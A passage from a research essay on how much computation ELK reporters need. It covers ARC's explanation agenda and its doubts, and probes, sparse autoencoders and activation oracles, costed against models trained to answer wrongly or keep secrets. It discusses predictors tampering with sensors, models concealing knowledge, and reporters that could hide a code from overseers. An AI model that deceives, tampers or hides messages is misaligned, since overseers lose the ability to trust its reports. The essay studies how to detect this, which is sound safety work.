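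The direct translator has to store the exact arrangement of cells that makes up each object, so its length grows in proportion to the objects' size. The rules of the grid stay the same length, and people's rules about how the objects behave grow more slowly than the objects do. If the objects are large enough, the translator is longer than the rules of the grid, and both longer and slower than the human simulator.

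An honest reporter can still need much less computation than the predictor. Suppose the predictor simulates 10^8 cells for 1,000 steps, which takes 10^11 updates. Checking one place for an object made of 10^6 cells takes 10^6 comparisons, a hundred-thousandth of the number of updates.

A predictor can be this short only if it applies the same few parameters over and over. Christiano and colleagues point out that it would also need a long description of how the world starts out, including the people in it and their psychology. They doubt that this removes the difficulty, but it does make it harder to imagine a translator longer than the whole predictor.

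If the predictor is an ordinary network that seldom reuses its parameters, a longer reporter does cost more to train. To estimate how much more, assume that a training step costs three times as much as running the same network once, which is roughly true of neural networks. Let *q* be the reporter's running cost as a fraction of the predictor's, and let *n* be the number of the reporter's training examples as a fraction of the predictor's. Each of the reporter's examples takes one run of the finished predictor and one training step of the reporter, so the overhead ratio is

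*r* = *n* × (1 + 3*q*) / 3.

A reporter that takes a tenth of the predictor's compute to run and a tenth as many examples adds about 4%. One that matches the predictor in both gives *r* = 1.3, and one that takes ten times the compute to run, with the same number of examples, gives *r* = 10. A reporter as complicated as its predictor would therefore probably exceed "a small amount more", but not by a factor of thousands.

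The formula assumes that gradient descent finds the reporter as easily as it finds predictors. If finding the reporter is more like guessing an encryption key, the formula no longer limits the compute needed, however short the reporter is.

### Letting consistency fill in the details

A long reporter may have a short description. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor that reasons about quarks, and a person who can say only that a diamond is some rare configuration of quarks that occurs in the Earth's mantle and is hard and sparkly. The reporter would store these facts instead of the full rule for recognising diamonds. A search would then find a rule consistent with them and with whatever else people know about diamonds.

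They expect this to help most when the predictor is very simple, because a simple predictor and a few facts may together determine the translation. In the Game of Life, for example, "the arrangement of cells that behaves like this" can be a short description of an enormous object. Learning the facts may also take fewer labels than learning the full rule.

But someone still has to do the search. The developer could run it once, before the reporter sees any questions, which would keep the answers fast but increase the compute needed for training. The increase depends on whether a partly correct rule already looks better than a wrong one. If it does, gradient descent can improve the rule step by step, but the search is hopeless if a million cells have to be right before anything behaves like a diamond.

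Consistency also isn't enough for the search to identify the reporter people want, because a human simulator agrees with most of what people believe about diamonds. The stored description would have to specify a family of rules that excludes the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't clear that such a family exists.

They also hoped to shorten the predictor's description. A translation between its concepts and human ones contains a lot of information about the predictor, so the same parameters might describe both the predictor and the reporter. This fails when the predictor is very simple, because its description can't be shortened much.

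### Reading what the predictor has already worked out

The reporter can use the predictor's work instead of repeating it. Suppose someone in the vault writes a message, encrypts it and destroys the original. An observer who sees only the encrypted text may never be able to recover the message. But a predictor that modeled the message being written may already represent it, and a direct translator could look it up.

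There is a limit to how long looking things up can take. Suppose the predictor has 10^13 variables and the reporter reads each of them once. The predictor had to compute every one, so reading them all should take no longer than making the prediction, and probably much less time. This is why Christiano and colleagues thought a penalty on computation time might favour honest answers.

That limit applies to running time. During training, the developer also has to find which variables to read and how to combine them. There are about 10^38 ways to choose three variables out of 10^13, roughly the number of possible values for the encryption key in the table. Gradient descent doesn't try these choices one at a time. It can make progress if a partly correct choice already improves the answers, but nothing guarantees that one will.

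### Whether a costly fact counts as known

ELK requires the reporter to reveal only what the predictor knows. A builder whose reporter misses a fact might therefore argue that the predictor never really knew it if extracting it takes a thousand times the compute used to train the predictor.

Without some independent test of knowledge, this argument is circular. Every reporter would pass, because every wrong answer would be attributed to the predictor's ignorance, with the reporter's failure as the only evidence. What counts as known would also depend on how much computation the developer could use. If extracting a fact took 20% of the computation used in training, the fact would count as known for a developer who could use 30% but not for one who could use 10%, even if their predictors were identical.

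The argument also conflicts with the report's own signs of knowledge, which don't depend on how hard the knowledge is to extract. Those signs imply that a SmartVault about to install a replica knows about it, no matter how hard that fact is to find in its parameters.

Christiano gives a better version in the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* (2022). He imagines that people have perfect labels for situations of any complexity. He says that if no efficient method could use even those labels to learn the difference between keeping people safe and tampering with the sensors, then in a deep sense the model doesn't "know" that it is tampering. This version is not circular, because a reporter can fail the test. If perfect labels would have been enough and the reporter still gets the answer wrong, its training strategy is at fault. The test needs a fixed meaning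 of "efficient", such as one based on the compute needed to train and run the model itself.

Christiano gives the example of a quick test for whether an odd number *n* is prime, which is to divide 2^(*n*−1) by *n* and see whether the remainder is 1. Every odd prime passes, but so does 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. Numbers can therefore pass for different reasons, much as a camera can show a diamond for different reasons.

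The calculation contains evidence of the difference. To find the remainder when 2^560 is divided by 561, a computer can start with 2^35 and square it four times, which gives the remainders 263, 166, 67, 1 and 1. If 561 were prime, only numbers with a remainder of 1 or 560 could have a square with a remainder of 1. The square of 67 also has a remainder of 1, so 561 isn't prime. Checking this takes almost no extra computation, but mathematicians had to work out where to look. Christiano wanted to know whether a general procedure could make such improvements mechanically.

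Even the better version doesn't help the owner of the SmartVault. If no practical method can distinguish tampering from protection, the search for good plans can't avoid the bad ones, and the owner still loses the diamond. Christiano considers this a deeper problem than ELK. He also expects bad plans to eventually outnumber good ones if keeping people safe continues to get harder.

### Explanations found alongside the model

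In 2022 ARC planned to solve ELK by explaining why a model usually behaves as it does and checking whether the same explanation covers a new case. Suppose a predictor often forecasts a smiling face on camera because it represents a person standing there. If it forecasts the same picture because someone will tamper with the camera, the usual explanation no longer applies. This check would not require translating all of the predictor's concepts into human ones.

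The explanations would be heuristic arguments, which give a best estimate without a proof, often by treating things as independent until somebody points out a connection. For example, some primes come in pairs that are two apart, such as 11 and 13. Near a million, about one number in 14 is prime, so if the primality of *n* and *n* + 2 were independent, about one number in 190 would start such a pair. But they are connected, because if *n* is odd then so is *n* + 2. Accounting for this and for similar effects of other divisors changes the estimate to about one in 145. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many such pairs, but mathematicians generally find the heuristic argument convincing.

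A heuristic argument about a neural network could be far too long for anyone to read, but the Alignment Research Center hoped it would at least be no longer than the network. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters. If 175 billion parameters are also enough to explain why the model connects the words "happy" and "smile", a random search for the explanation should take no longer than a random search for the model.

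Real training improves a model in small steps, so each step would need an addition to the explanation no larger than the change to the model. Christiano thought this reasoning could plausibly extend to gradient descent, but he didn't prove that it does. If it does, finding the explanation might take about as much computation as finding the model, an overhead ratio of about 1.

He then found a problem with the premise. The rules of the Game of Life take perhaps 200 bits to specify, while the explanation for some regularity in it might involve a particular pattern of 250 cells. If each cell takes one bit, an exhaustive search for the pattern would take 2^50 (about 10^15) times as long as a search for the rules.

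The glider, a small pattern that travels across the grid, suggests a possible solution. Gliders often appear by chance when the grid starts out random, and they can cause a noticeable regularity only if the grid is large enough for many of them to appear. A search through as many random cells as the model simulates should therefore find a glider too. Christiano concluded that finding an explanation might take no more computation than finding *and running* the model. One such search takes negligible computation compared with training, but a new search for every input could double the running time.

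A structure that doesn't appear by chance would be more of a threat. Suppose a training process picks two huge prime numbers, multiplies them and keeps only the product. Multiplying them is fast, but if they are large enough, no known method lets an ordinary computer recover them in a practical amount of time. Anyone who watched the training could write the primes down, but someone who received only the finished model might never find them. In 2022 Christiano knew of no clear counterexample to the hope that explanations can be found without too much computation, but he had no strong argument for it in the worst case.

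### Matolcsi's doubts

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC as a theoretical researcher for a little over a year, explained in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) why he became sceptical. According to him, ARC limited the computation for finding explanations to a percentage of the model's training computation, and hoped to keep that percentage small enough to be practical.

He doubted that anyone could make the search use that budget on the right things. Some of a model's behaviour has no explanation inside the model. For example, GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" simply because its training data did. Other behaviour has an explanation that the model never learned. A model may have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without learning a theory of gravity. If the search gets credit for deeper explanations, it may use up its budget rediscovering Newton's physics before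 it explains the reasoning behind a deception. Matolcsi warned that such a search could take arbitrarily more computation than training the model.

ARC usually answered that an explanation has to cover only what the model knows. Matolcsi never understood how to turn that into a procedure. The answer also risks being circular, because without an independent measure of what the model knows, anything the search failed to explain would count as something the model doesn't know.

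He also raised a practical problem. An AI company may keep building on a base model it trained years earlier, when nobody was looking for explanations. ARC might then have to ask the company to train a new model from scratch. Retraining would cost as much as the original run, and if finding the explanation cost as much again, the overhead ratio would be 2.

A 2026 reply, apparently from Christiano, says that ARC no longer expects to divide a budget among things to explain. It now wants a single explanation, about as large as the model and learned during training, that lets a computer answer typical questions about the model. The explanation leaves out details with no pattern behind them, and the computer spends more time on those when a question comes up. This answers part of Matolcsi's objection by limiting the explanation's size, but it doesn't show that gradient descent can find the explanation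 with a practical amount of compute.

### From training cost to the cost of sampling

By then the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had also adopted another standard, described in its *Competing with sampling* (2025). Suppose a developer wants to know how often a model will do something that an automatic detector classifies as a catastrophe. The obvious method is to sample, running the model on random inputs and counting the catastrophes. But if a catastrophe requires three independent failures, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is 10^-18, and sampling would take about 10^18 runs. A developer who understood that the failures were independent could estimate each probability separately, with about three million runs in all, and multiply the results.

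ARC conjectures that a method based on a network's structure can always do at least as well as sampling. In its simplest form, the conjecture says that any network *M* with parameters *θ* has an explanation *π* that a computer can use to estimate the network's average output. For every tolerance *ε*, it requires that:

- the length of *π* is at most proportional to the length of *θ*;
- the estimate takes time at most proportional to Time(*M*) / *ε*²;
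- the squared error is at most *ε*² × Var(*M*), where Var(*M*) is the variance of the network's output.

The limits on time and expected squared error come from averaging 1/*ε*² random runs, so with *ε* = 0.1 the estimate may take about as long as 100 runs. The estimate also has to follow from the network's structure, not from the assumption that a few test runs are typical, though ARC has no formal definition of this requirement. In the final version, the computer has to answer randomly chosen questions about the network, because otherwise the explanation could contain the answer.

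None of this limits how much computation it takes to find the explanation. The Alignment Research Center therefore adds a "train and explain" version, in which an explaining algorithm follows the training and its running time is at most proportional to the training time. The explaining algorithm gets the same random numbers as the training algorithm, so in the example with the two primes, it would have access to the primes before they disappeared.

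Strictly speaking, "at most proportional" allows any fixed multiple, even a thousand. The accompanying comment gives a more definite case, in which finding the explanation takes as long as finding the model's parameters. This doubles the total time, which the post calls "a small price to pay for avoiding catastrophe".

The standard still limits training overhead, but ARC has relaxed the limit. Xu had hoped for an overhead of about 10%, but by 2025 ARC counted an overhead ratio of 1 as small.

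The comparison with sampling limits the compute needed to *use* an explanation, but this limit is much looser than the ELK report's limit on running time, since a single estimate may take as long as hundreds of runs. A SmartVault that needed an estimate for every plan would be far too slow. But ARC wants to use the estimates during training, to make catastrophes less likely, so the compute they use would count towards *r*. Suppose each training step uses 1,000 examples and takes as much compute as 3,000 runs. An estimate at every step with *ε* = 0.1 would add about 3%. With *ε* = 0.01, each estimate would take 10,000 runs and more than quadruple the compute needed for training. A method can therefore match sampling and still use too much compute to meet the original cost requirement.

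The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) published results mostly concern how its estimates compare with sampling. In *AlgZoo*, which deals with models of fewer than 1,500 parameters, ARC says that for practical purposes it judges an estimate by its error for a given amount of computation. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports estimates for wide networks with random parameters that are more accurate than sampling, although the method never runs the network. But these networks are untrained, so the result is little evidence of how much computation it takes to explain what training produces. ARC compares the result to part of the base case in a proof by induction.

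Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, still describes the main risk in terms of the resources needed to find explanations. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he says that all computational phenomena very likely have good explanations. Matolcsi mentions the Hadamard conjecture as an awkward case. Mathematicians overwhelmingly believe this fairly simple statement, but ARC could find no simple heuristic argument for it.

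Christiano is less confident that explaining a phenomenon is "not too much harder" than finding it, and puts the chance at less than 50%. He takes some encouragement from mathematicians, who have found thousands of phenomena by hand and reliably explained them by hand, and he hopes that gradient descent can likewise explain what it finds. That history doesn't show how much harder explaining is than finding, and "not too much harder" is as vague as "a small amount more" was in 2021. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach fails, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

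## What reporters trained on present-day models cost

While ARC looks for explanations that would work for any model, other researchers have trained reporters for existing language models. Most of these reporters leave the original model's parameters unchanged, so its performance stays the same when nobody asks a question. Training the reporter takes extra computation, and answering questions takes extra time.

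Few of these researchers state how much compute it took to train their reporter as a share of the compute used to train the original model, but two rules of thumb give an estimate. Training a network takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), and running it takes about 2. The overhead ratios below are calculated from these rules, except for one that Google DeepMind states.

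### Probes on models that answer wrongly

The smallest kind of reporter is a linear probe. It multiplies each of a model's activations (the numbers the model computes on the way to its output) by a weight, then adds up the results to score how likely a statement is to be true.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested whether a probe can still find the truth when the model's answer is wrong. They fine-tuned eight language models separately on each of 12 sets of questions, producing 96 models. Each learned to answer correctly if the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake if it contained "Bob". On addition problems, for example, the "Bob" answer was the true sum with its first digit raised by one.

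Mallen and colleagues trained the probe only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions. On those questions the model's answer is also the correct one, so the probe could learn to track either, much as ELK's training data fit both the direct translator and the human simulator. They then tested the probe on the hardest quarter of Bob's questions, where the model's answer differs from the correct one.

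They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is chance. Their best probe reached 0.79 on Bob's hard questions, closing about 75% of the gap between a probe trained to agree with Bob (0.53) and one trained and tested on Alice's prompts (0.87). It closed 89% of the gap when the test questions were no harder than the training questions.

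The same method did worse than its average on science questions, where it closed only 40% of the gap. Probes on a model's middle layers usually matched the truth, but probes on later layers sometimes matched Bob's answers. Mallen and colleagues also tried methods that need almost no labels because they look for a pattern that gives a statement and its negation opposite scores. These closed 54% of the gap when trained on easy questions, but only 15% and 36% when trained on all the questions, which is how their inventors intended them to be used.

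Training a probe takes very little compute. Each probe was trained on up to 4,000 questions, and the largest model in the experiment, Pythia 12B, has 12 billion parameters. If a question takes 100 tokens (an assumption) and the model processes it once with each possible answer, producing the activations takes about 2 × 10^16 operations. Fitting the probe's weights adds almost nothing. Training Pythia 12B itself on about 300 billion tokens took about 2 × 10^22 operations, so the overhead ratio is about one in a million. A probe works for only one kind of question, but a thousand probes would add only about 0.1%.

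Later work built on the method. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) repeated the experiment on recurrent networks, a different design of language model. *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (2025) applied probes to a language model that was judging other texts, and found that the probes were more accurate and efficient than asking the model for its verdict.

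*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* changes how the model itself is trained instead of adding a separate reporter. In one experiment, a model with 7 billion parameters checked people's answers to one-digit sums, and the training rewarded it for agreeing with wrong answers. A label on each example described how easily the evaluator could be swayed. When the label described an evaluator who could not be swayed at all, the model was right 73.8% of the time, compared with 51.5% for a model trained without labels. But in three of the nine training runs, it still agreed with people's mistakes. The labels add only a few tokens to each prompt, so the method should take little more compute than ordinary training.

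### Dictionaries of features

To train a probe, a developer needs to know what to look for and needs labelled examples of it. A sparse autoencoder needs neither. It learns a dictionary of features, each of which is a pattern in the activations, and describes any given activation as a combination of a few of them. Its loss is

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* × (number of features in use),

where *x* is the activation, *x̂* is the version rebuilt from the features, and *λ* sets how strongly training favours short descriptions. People then read passages where a feature is active and try to work out what it stands for.

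Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024), a large collection of these dictionaries, took about 15% as much computation as training Gemma 2 9B, a language model with 9 billion parameters. That is an overhead ratio of 0.15, above the 0.10 that Xu had hoped for. The ratio overstates the overhead for that one model, because the collection also covers a smaller model and part of a larger one, and because the figure for training Gemma 2 9B leaves out the computation used to generate some of its training data.

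The *Gemma Scope* project also trained far more than one reporter. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) wanted to cover every layer of the two smaller models, so the main release has more than 400 dictionaries, each trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens. They report that eight chips can process 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds when training a dictionary of 131,000 features. At that speed, 8 billion tokens take about a day.

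To turn this into a ratio, we need to know how much computation it took to train Gemma 2 9B. Lieberum and colleagues estimate that the whole collection took over 20% of the computation used to train GPT-3. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on roughly 300 billion tokens, which works out to 3.2 × 10^23 operations. If 20% of that is 15% of the computation used to train Gemma 2 9B, then training Gemma 2 9B took about 4.2 × 10^23 operations.

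The dictionary of 131,000 features has about 940 million parameters, so training it takes about 4.5 × 10^19 operations. Running Gemma 2 9B on 8 billion tokens to collect the activations takes up to 1.4 × 10^20 operations, about three times as many. Together they add about 0.05% to the computation used to train the model.

The *Gemma Scope 2* collection covers five models with between 270 million and 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind (2025) gives its size as over a trillion trained parameters and about 110 petabytes of stored data, but neither figure is enough to establish an overhead ratio. The technical paper by McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) lists dictionaries of about 16,000 to a million features for all five models. If the same number of features is enough for a larger model, the overhead of a single dictionary falls as models grow, but a more capable model might need more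 features because it may use more concepts.

Neither collection has a figure comparable to the probe's 0.79, because a dictionary doesn't produce answers to questions. Lieberum and colleagues measured, for example, how much worse the model predicts when the rebuilt activations replace the real ones. To get an answer about the diamond, someone would have to find the relevant features and interpret them correctly. Weak supervision is a problem here too, since people who have never heard of an attack on the camera's memory may not recognise the feature that represents it.

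### Language models that read activations

The closest thing to the reporter that Christiano and colleagues described is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them. Researchers call this task LatentQA. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the original method has a commercial language model write prompts that give the target model a trait, and questions and answers about that trait. The reporter then learns to answer the questions from the target's activations.

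Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained more general readers. An activation oracle starts as a copy of the target model, and training adjusts only a small set of added parameters. Besides answering questions about traits, the oracle is trained to answer yes-or-no questions about a text and to predict the words that come before or after the activations it receives.

To test the oracles, Karvonen and colleagues used models that other researchers had fine-tuned to keep secrets. Some of these models gave hints about a word but never said it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. With models that followed a hidden instruction, the oracle was right 59% of the time and the best earlier method 52%. The oracle also did better than the best earlier method, which used sparse autoencoders,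 on models that concealed what they had inferred about the user's gender. Its training had included no activations from fine-tuned models.

These results are good compared with those of other methods, but the oracle would often mislead an owner who relied on it. Karvonen and colleagues say that it frequently guesses wrong and that, because it was not trained to express doubt, it answers even when its confidence is low.

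Its training used about 65 million tokens. For Gemma 2 9B, that comes to 3.5 × 10^18 operations, an overhead ratio of about 0.000008. The chip time gives a rough check. Karvonen and colleagues trained an oracle for a model with 8 billion parameters in 10 hours on one H100, which can do about 10^15 operations a second. Even at full speed for all 10 hours, that is 3.6 × 10^19 operations, so the ratio for a model like Gemma 2 9B would be about 0.0001.

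These figures leave out the computation used to write the questions and answers. OpenAI's o1 wrote the original set, and *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) used Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 to write a better one for a target model with 8 billion parameters. Both o1 and Sonnet 4.6 are much more capable than the models whose activations the oracles read. A developer working on the most capable model in the world would have no stronger model to write the questions, and under ARC's rules the cost of training an assistant to write them would count.

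Bauer and colleagues also gave the oracle activations from more layers and trained it on text that the target model had written itself. This raised its score on a new set of tests from 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 means chance, with the same 50 million tokens of training. Because an oracle is about as large as its target, its overhead ratio is roughly its number of training tokens divided by the target's. This oracle's overhead would reach 10% only if its target had trained on 500 million tokens or fewer, and modern language models train on trillions.

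The improved oracle still often makes things up. On the secret-word test, an oracle was right 46.6% of the time. To filter out such errors, Bauer and colleagues asked it each question ten times and accepted an answer only if at least 80% of the attempts agreed. This produced an answer in 19.4% of cases, and 94.3% of those answers were right. For every 1,000 questions, the method leaves about 11 wrong answers instead of 534, but discards about 280 correct ones.

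Asking ten times also adds running time. Suppose the SmartVault's predictor processes 10,000 tokens for each plan, and an oracle of the same size needs 100 tokens to read the activations and answer. One answer adds 1% to the running time, and ten add up to 10%. A probe would add almost no running time.

### Reading the model or reconstructing the text

A correct answer from an oracle doesn't prove that it found information that only the model had. The oracle may use the activations to reconstruct the model's input text, then answer from that text as any outside reader could. Researchers call this text inversion, and it closely resembles what the human simulator does.

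Bauer and colleagues trained a model on the text alone and found that it did about as well as the oracle, though they consider the result too uncertain to be strong evidence. They also tested whether the oracle's answers change when it receives activations from identical words that followed different passages. Their oracle did substantially better on this test than the original oracle.

A harder test uses facts that appear nowhere in the text. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on the tastes and origins of 100 invented people, then gave each model only a person's name. Oracles reading the resulting activations answered about 14% of questions correctly for the three openly available models, compared with about 5% for untrained copies. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35% correctly. The fine-tuned models themselves could answer more than 80% of open-ended questions about these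 people, but they did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* lists the ability to generalise among the technical challenges of the original LatentQA method. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) couldn't reproduce LatentQA from the released code and trained model, and left it out of its comparison because a broken reader would have made its own method look better than it was.

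Newer work tries to do without written answers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. This is close to the contest proposals that drew ARC's objection that a reporter could hide a code in its wording. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that the descriptions read as plausible interpretations and become more informative during training, which is encouraging but doesn't rule out a code in some other model. The method's overhead ratio has not been established.

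### What the ratios can and cannot show

| Reporter | Extra training computation (operations) | Overhead ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linear probe for Pythia 12B | 2 × 10^16 | 0.000001 | AUROC of 0.79 on Bob's hard questions, averaged over all the models |
| Activation oracle for Gemma 2 9B | 3.5 × 10^18 | 0.000008 | named 21% of secret words |
| One dictionary of 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B | 2 × 10^20 | 0.0005 | doesn't answer questions |
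| All of Gemma Scope, compared with Gemma 2 9B | 6 × 10^22 | 0.15 | doesn't answer questions |

Most of these reporters easily meet the cost requirement for training, but none answers reliably enough to protect a diamond. We can't use the cost of a reporter that names 21% of secret words to predict the cost of one that names them all. A developer trying to improve the oracle could spend about 12,000 times as much on it before its overhead reached 10%.

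It is less clear whether more computation would help. Karvonen and colleagues got better results from a million training examples than from 400,000. But Bauer and colleagues saw most of the improvement in the first tenth of training, and they warn that a falling loss doesn't always mean better answers. Oracles they trained on narrow tasks could match linear probes but never clearly beat them, although an oracle takes far more computation to train.

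Even a reporter that needed few resources and made no mistakes on these models would leave ARC's question open, because ARC wants a strategy that works whatever the predictor has learned. The quirky models were a favourable case. When Mallen and colleagues gave a probe the correct labels for Bob's prompts, it scored 0.862, almost the same as the 0.867 for Alice's. The fine-tuning had changed what the models said, but the truth could still be recovered with a weighted sum. The breaker is free to describe a predictor for which no such sum exists.

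Finding an honest reporter that took a thousand times the predictor's training computation would be just as inconclusive, because another might take far less. Gemma Scope, for example, added about 15% to the training computation of the model whose activations it reads, but a probe that answers a single kind of question can read activations while adding only about a millionth.
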